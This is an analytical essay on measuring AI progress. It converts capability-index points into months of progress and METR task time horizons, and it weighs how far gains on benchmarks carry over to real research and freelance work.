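The frontier has risen in a straight line on the index since late 2024, which is also evidence for the scale because the method uses no release dates. If the units were badly unequal, real progress would have to curve the opposite way to produce a straight line. Lewis suggests this could happen because people keep adjusting benchmarks to fit the newest models, but it would still take a coincidence for the two effects to cancel closely. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* adds that the index uses more data, and more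 varied data, than time horizons do, and argues that it is therefore more likely to show AI progress as linear if it is linear. Variety makes the index less dependent on any one test, but it doesn't make the units equal.

People's impressions of the models, though only a rough check, don't give much support to the claim that equal gaps are equally impressive. Ho and colleagues estimated that the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 might be twice as large as the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people found the later jump less impressive. Lewis quotes them suggesting that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data made the older scores unreliable. Lewis instead attributes the sizes of the gaps to the statistical assumptions.

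Epoch AI warns that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. The safest reading is that equal gaps mean roughly equal gains in the odds of success on benchmarks, but not necessarily in usefulness or danger.

### Months of learning in schools

Education researchers have long converted gaps in test scores into "months of learning" by dividing them by the usual gain in a school year. Baird and Pane (2019), in *Translating Standardized Effects of Education Programs Into More Interpretable Metrics*, compared this with three other ways of explaining test gains and judged it the worst. The result depends on a child's age, because yearly gains usually shrink as children get older. If 8-year-olds gain 10 points a year and 15-year-olds gain 2, a 2-point gap is about two and a half months of learning for the younger group and a whole year for the older one. The yearly gains also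 depend on how researchers join the tests for different ages into one scale. According to Lewis, some methods make children's progress seem to level off and others make it seem to accelerate, and there is little evidence for which is right. The ECI joins tests in a similar way but uses much less data than a test of human ability, which may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people.

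### From index points to hours of work

One way to give index points a more familiar meaning is to convert them into METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to a random 60% or so of the models that METR had measured and checked it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is the model's capability on the paper's original scale. The formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. It gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, the same as the METR estimates Lee (2026) lists in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

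The time horizon doubles whenever C rises by ln 2 ÷ 3.69 = 0.19, which is about 4.5 ECI points. When Epoch AI launched the index, it gave a rounder figure of 5 points per doubling. In their main text, Ho and colleagues also estimate that the frontier's time horizon doubles about every five months, but the calculation in their footnote gives four.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the same rule of about five points per doubling for the 80% time horizon. A formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows why one rule can work for both success rates:

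80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

Here β measures how sharply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a β of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β were the same for every model, the two horizons would differ by a constant factor, so they would double in the same amount of time. METR estimates β separately for each model, so this is only approximately true.

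The rule also explains why a straight line on an ECI chart becomes exponential growth on a chart of hours. Suppose a model with an ECI score of 150 has a time horizon of two hours, and the frontier then rises at 14.2 points a year:

| Months from the start | ECI score | Time horizon | Hours added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 2 hours | |
| 4.2 | 155 | 4 hours | 2 |
| 8.5 | 160 | 8 hours | 4 |
| 12.7 | 165 | 16 hours | 8 |

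Both columns describe the same progress, but the index rises steadily while the hours added grow faster and faster. METR's charts often use a logarithmic axis, on which the growth looks like a straight line.

Treating each minute of time horizon as an equal amount of progress leads to strange results. Lewis notes that METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, the step between those two models is larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, but on the ECI it is only 5 points.

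A forecaster who wants months from time horizons should therefore count doublings:

months of progress = log₂(newer horizon ÷ older horizon) × months per doubling

The step from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings. At 4.2 months per doubling, that is 5.5 months of progress, compared with 4.2 months from the ECI scores. The difference is small considering how uncertain both measurements are.

Lewis suggests that the exponential growth may come from how long tasks take people, not from how AI improves. The time a person needs seems to rise exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady gains in AI ability would repeatedly double the length of task AI can complete. Someone could reply that hours are the more meaningful unit because employers pay for labor by the hour. Measuring time horizons cannot settle this, because both sides accept the same data and disagree about what should count as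 an equal step.

Thermometers once had a milder form of this problem. Mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates as they warm, so scales based on them disagree. Physicists eventually developed a better scale by improving their theories and instruments together. Lewis thinks this will be harder for AI, because measures of AI progress produce curves with different overall shapes, not just small distortions.

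### Testing the conversion on Claude Mythos Preview

Several people used capability scores to forecast Mythos Preview's time horizon before METR published a measurement:

| Source | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Forecast from 8.6 months of progress | 87 hours |
| abstatisticalconsulting, from the AECI | 40.3 hours |
| Donahue, from a different capability score | 16 hours |
| METR's measurement | at least 16 hours |

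The 87-hour forecast, from April 2026, applied 2.86 doublings to Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours. A time horizon that doubles every three months would double 2.86 times in 8.6 months.

abstatisticalconsulting instead fitted a line between AECI scores and the logarithm of METR's results. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, did much the same with another score based on item response theory and 14 models from the reasoning era. Both lines matched past results almost perfectly, with an R² of more than 0.99 for the first and 0.977 for the second. Yet their forecasts for one new model differed by a factor of 2.5, or 1.3 doublings. A close fit to past models is clearly no guarantee of an accurate forecast beyond them.

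METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026. METR's 95% confidence interval for the model runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Of the three forecasts, only the 87-hour one is outside that interval.

This doesn't settle the matter, mainly because METR had too few hard tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or longer. abstatisticalconsulting adds that the longest takes 30 hours and that very few take more than 16. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Models with true horizons of 40 and 87 hours might both solve nearly every task and get similar results. The version that Anthropic later gave to its partners was also stronger in cybersecurity than the one METR tested,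 and may have been stronger in other areas.

The starting point of the 87-hour forecast was uncertain too. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Applying 2.86 doublings to both ends gives a range of 36 to 479 hours, which overlaps METR's interval for Mythos Preview.

The 80% time horizon is a better test because it is well within the range of METR's tasks. abstatisticalconsulting predicted 5.5 hours, and Naam puts the measured value at about 4 hours, which is lower by about half a doubling, or a little over two ECI points. The 87-hour forecast did not include an 80% figure, but the same ratio between the two horizons would imply about 12 hours, three times the measured value. So the 87-hour forecast was probably much too high, at least for the version METR tested.

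The figure of 8.6 months was probably too high, so that failure doesn't show that index points convert badly into task length. The better estimate of 6.1 months gives two doublings and a time horizon of 49 hours, which is inside METR's interval. The error could be in the number of months, the assumed doubling time or the link between the index and task length, and we can't tell which from one measurement near the limit of METR's tasks.

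### Months on a different yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of progress that uses no benchmark tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's models predict internal OpenAI code that they did not see in training. The measure is log-perplexity, and a lower value means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.91 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 40% on average (geometric mean).

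GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76, or a probability of about 47%.

As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were close together on this scale, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and most of the improvement since GPT-4 came with GPT-5.3 and later models. On the ECI, by contrast, GPT-5 was already 23.8 points above GPT-4, or 20 months of progress at the recent pace.

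The choice of reference period matters even more for log-perplexity than for the ECI. Log-perplexity fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4 in March 2023. At that rate, the further fall from 0.91 to 0.76 equals almost two years of progress. A slope measured from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would be close to zero, so the same fall would convert into a huge and meaningless number of months.

The two measures disagree partly because they track different things. Log-perplexity describes the model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. OpenAI acknowledges that log-perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, which account for much of the rise in benchmark scores since 2024. Measurement error may also explain part of the pattern. thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change OpenAI made with GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens.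 Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though thezvi doubts it.

Log-perplexity doesn't have equal units either. Some of the text is impossible to predict, so no model can get below some unknown floor. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove almost half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only a sixth if it were zero. OpenAI expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If so, a constant pace of real progress would look like a slowdown in log-perplexity.

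Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they can better understand and monitor their models. Such a limit works even if the scale's units are unequal, because developers only need to know whether a model has passed it, but a limit on the rate of progress, like the one in Anthropic's policy, needs a scale with equal steps.

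## From months on benchmarks to months of real-world progress

Six months of progress on benchmarks may bring more or less than six months' worth of improvement to the people who use a model, because benchmarks differ from most real work. As Lee points out, benchmark tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to check. Tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, their goals may change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

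### Level gaps and rate gaps

A level gap means that models do worse on real tasks than on benchmark tasks at a given time. A rate gap means that their performance on real tasks also improves more slowly.

Suppose time horizons on a hypothetical benchmark double every three months. The newer of two models represents six months of progress, or two doublings. The table shows their time horizons on the benchmark, and on real tasks with and without a rate gap:

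| | Older model | Newer model | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 8 hours | 32 hours | 2 |
| Real tasks, level gap only | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 2 |
| Real tasks, level gap and rate gap | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 |

With only a level gap, both models have time horizons 32 times shorter on real tasks than on the benchmark. The newer model is still two doublings ahead, so the six months need no correction. With a rate gap as well, the newer model is only one doubling ahead on real tasks. One doubling would take three months if real tasks kept pace with the benchmark, so the corrected figure is three months rather than six.

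The three months are months at the benchmark's pace. If time horizons on real tasks have always doubled every six months, one doubling on those tasks is still six months of progress at their pace. The discount matters when a forecaster uses a benchmark's pace to predict progress on real tasks. If a milestone is three doublings away on those tasks, the forecaster would predict nine months, but it would take 18 at the real pace.

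A level gap can also delay milestones, even though it doesn't change the number of months between two models. A 32-fold gap is five doublings, so without a rate gap, models would reach any given time horizon on real tasks 15 months after reaching it on the benchmark.

Levels are hard to measure even on benchmarks. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as exact, although some tasks had few attempts and others had no successful ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide the time horizons by 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% change would move a six-month figure by 0.6 months.

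ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. That would make those tasks look too short, and the doubling time could be wrong.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR tested models on longer and messier tasks in an update of 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on skills that matter for AI research and fitted METR's own capability index, the MCI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original suite, and others that are more open-ended.

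Some capabilities kept improving exponentially. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the time horizons on METR's earlier plot, shorter than the seven months METR first found for 2019 to 2025.

The results were weaker on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago.

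This is good evidence of a gap in level but little evidence about the rate of progress. Models have improved at designing evaluations, but two verbal ratings don't show by how much, so nobody can convert the change into months. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

There are reasons to expect a rate gap. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), argues that easy checking helps during the task as well as in training, because a model can write its own tests and keep working until its program passes them. Mistakes then matter much less.

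Greenblatt estimated in March 2026 that the 50% time horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. In two software projects that would have taken people 3 to 30 years, Greenblatt's AI agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research task, where the agents had to choose which ideas to pursue, they made between a few days and a little over a week of progress.

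Greenblatt thinks models' judgement is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. One possible reason is that judgement depends mostly on pretraining, which Greenblatt guesses is progressing two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If so, six months of progress on benchmarks would bring only two to three months' worth of improvement in judgement. This estimate depends on guesses about how fast pretraining is progressing and where judgement comes from.

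### OpenAI's data on its researchers' tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers coding agents' work on tasks that the company's research staff needed done. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether the coding agents had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Tasks completed with human help could still count as successes, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

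In a November report with the same main title, OpenAI gave these estimated success rates for work that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Increase in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March. At those success rates, the length of task they could complete therefore more than doubled in seven months.

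Part of the rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers delegate, rather than from better models. OpenAI warns of this possibility, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Suppose a team gives its agents equal numbers of both kinds, for an overall success rate of 52%. If monitoring then grows to 70% of the tasks, the overall rate rises to 63% with no improvement in the agents.

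The success rates could also understate the improvement if the tasks within each time group became harder to do well. OpenAI said in September that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level work.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes may make the data more like a benchmark, because outcomes are probably easiest to judge on tasks that are easy to check. Some apparent successes may also need more work, since TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly complete tasks can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

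### Naam's argument that the gap is large and growing

In November 2026, Naam used the OpenAI data and similar data from Google DeepMind to argue that charts of benchmark progress badly mislead people about real work. Naam estimates that the time horizon at an 80% success rate is about 16 minutes for tasks inside OpenAI and 9 minutes for tasks inside Google. The time horizons estimated from the ECI are about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

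Taken at face value, a 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about 21 months at the reference trend's 4.2 months per doubling. Performance on real tasks at OpenAI would then be almost two years behind the benchmark. That lag alone wouldn't change the number of months between two models, but a widening gap would, and Naam claims the gap is widening. At 80% success, OpenAI's time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

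Part of the level gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the company data use experts' times, correcting for a tenfold difference would leave gaps of only about threefold and fourfold. That is close to Greenblatt's March estimate that time horizons were two or three times shorter on internal company tasks than on METR's tasks, though Greenblatt used a 50% success rate.

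The 80% threshold also makes the result very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, perhaps because of ambiguous instructions or a broken tool. Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of four hours and an 80% time horizon of one hour. If 15% of its tasks then become impossible whatever their length, it has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With METR's formula and a β of 1, the 80% time horizon falls from 1 hour to 15 minutes, while the 50% time horizon falls only from 4 hours to 2.8 hours.

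Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such tasks and says the adjustment hardly affects the overall conclusions. But it does affect the 80% time horizon, which in the example would double to 30 minutes if 10% of the tasks were impossible instead of 15%.

The threshold matters even more for the claim that the gap is growing. A forecaster can estimate time horizons from OpenAI's four published success rates by assuming that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line each time the task length doubles. Placing the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middles of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, gives these results:

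| Success rate | Time horizon in March | Time horizon in October | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 |

The 80% time horizon hardly grows, as Naam found, but the 35% time horizon doubles about as fast as in METR's benchmark results. This is because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so success now declines less steeply with task length. Slow growth at 80% matters to an employer who can't check an agent's work, but it doesn't show that progress on real tasks in general is falling further behind progress on benchmarks.

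The last row is also the least reliable, because it extends the line from tasks of several hours to tasks of about 15 minutes. Even with good data on short tasks, four months is a short period for measuring growth at this threshold. Given the slopes of the March and October lines, one doubling of the time horizon would raise the success rate on tasks of a given length from 80% to between 86% and 89%. A change in which tasks researchers delegate could easily hide an increase of that size.

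OpenAI also changed its method between September and November. Google has published figures for only one period, so those figures can't show whether a gap is growing. Greenblatt, writing in March, saw no sign that the gap on internal company tasks was growing rapidly.

Naam's article has already influenced the debate about timelines. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* uses Naam's main chart to answer a critic who cited exponential growth on the ECI and in METR's time horizons. This use of the chart is a fair reply to anyone who reads benchmark time horizons as the length of real tasks, but it adds no new evidence about the rate of progress.

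### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index points to much faster progress. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

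The best agent's odds of success therefore rose 27-fold in 13 months. If the odds on OpenAI's internal tasks kept rising at their March-to-October rate, they would increase only 7- to 11-fold in 13 months.

The same gain in capability raises the odds more on some tests than on others, so even this doesn't prove that freelance work is improving faster than benchmarks predict. On an ECI benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a 27-fold increase in the odds corresponds to about 16 index points. The reference trend rises by 15.4 points in 13 months. So the Remote Labor Index results fit the ordinary trend if that test is about as steep as ARC-AGI, but if it is less steep, freelance work has improved faster than the trend.

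The estimate also depends on a single model. With the 21% scored by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the odds would increase only tenfold, or about 11 points at the same slope. Freelance projects also usually come with a brief and end with something the client can inspect, so progress on them may not carry over to choosing a research direction or managing a team. Still, the results are strong evidence against the idea that fast progress is limited to artificial tests.

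### Discounting a six-month figure

A forecaster who wants to allow for a rate gap needs doubling times for benchmarks and for real tasks:

discounted months = benchmark months × (benchmark months per doubling ÷ real-task months per doubling)

OpenAI's data provide a rough estimate of both. According to the iXBT article, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, close to the public index's 16.7 points a year since GPT-5. At five points per doubling, 16.4 points a year means benchmark time horizons double every 3.7 months.

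At a 50% success rate, the time horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks doubled every 5.0 months. Six months of benchmark progress then becomes 6 × 3.7 ÷ 5.0 = 4.4 months. The other success rates give very different answers:

| Success rate on real tasks | Months per doubling | Six months on benchmarks becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3.8 | 5.8 months |
| 50% | 5.0 | 4.4 months |
| 80% | 19 | 1.2 months |

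The 50% row is the most useful for a general estimate. The October rates of 46% and 35% are fairly close to 50%, so the calculation extrapolates less than it does for 80%. METR's main time horizons also use a 50% threshold.

The 80% row is sensitive to small errors in the success rates. If the true success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October was 32% instead of 35%, the discounted figure at 80% would triple from 1.2 months to 3.6, while the figure at 50% would rise only from 4.4 months to 4.6.

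All three rows share other weaknesses. The rule of five points per doubling is approximate, and using 4.5 instead would lower the 50% figure to 3.9 months. OpenAI's internal index may not have exactly the same scale as the public one. The rate on real tasks comes from two dates at one company, where an AI classifier judged the outcomes and researchers could change which tasks they delegated. Researchers were also using far more computing power by October, when the median researcher's daily use of agents cost $2,400 at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. If some of the extra spending went to longer attempts at each task, it explains part of the rise in success rates.

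A forecaster should therefore report both the original figure and the discounted one. A reasonable summary of OpenAI's data is "six months of progress on benchmarks, perhaps four or five on well-defined research tasks." For work that depends on judgement, Greenblatt's guess would give two to three months. The Remote Labor Index provides no clear reason to discount the figure for freelance projects.

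The discount also doesn't remove the uncertainty in the index scores. Assuming independent score errors, the 90% range for progress from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5 was 3.3 to 9.4 months. Applying the 50% discount changes that range to 2.4 to 6.9 months, without accounting for errors in the discount itself.
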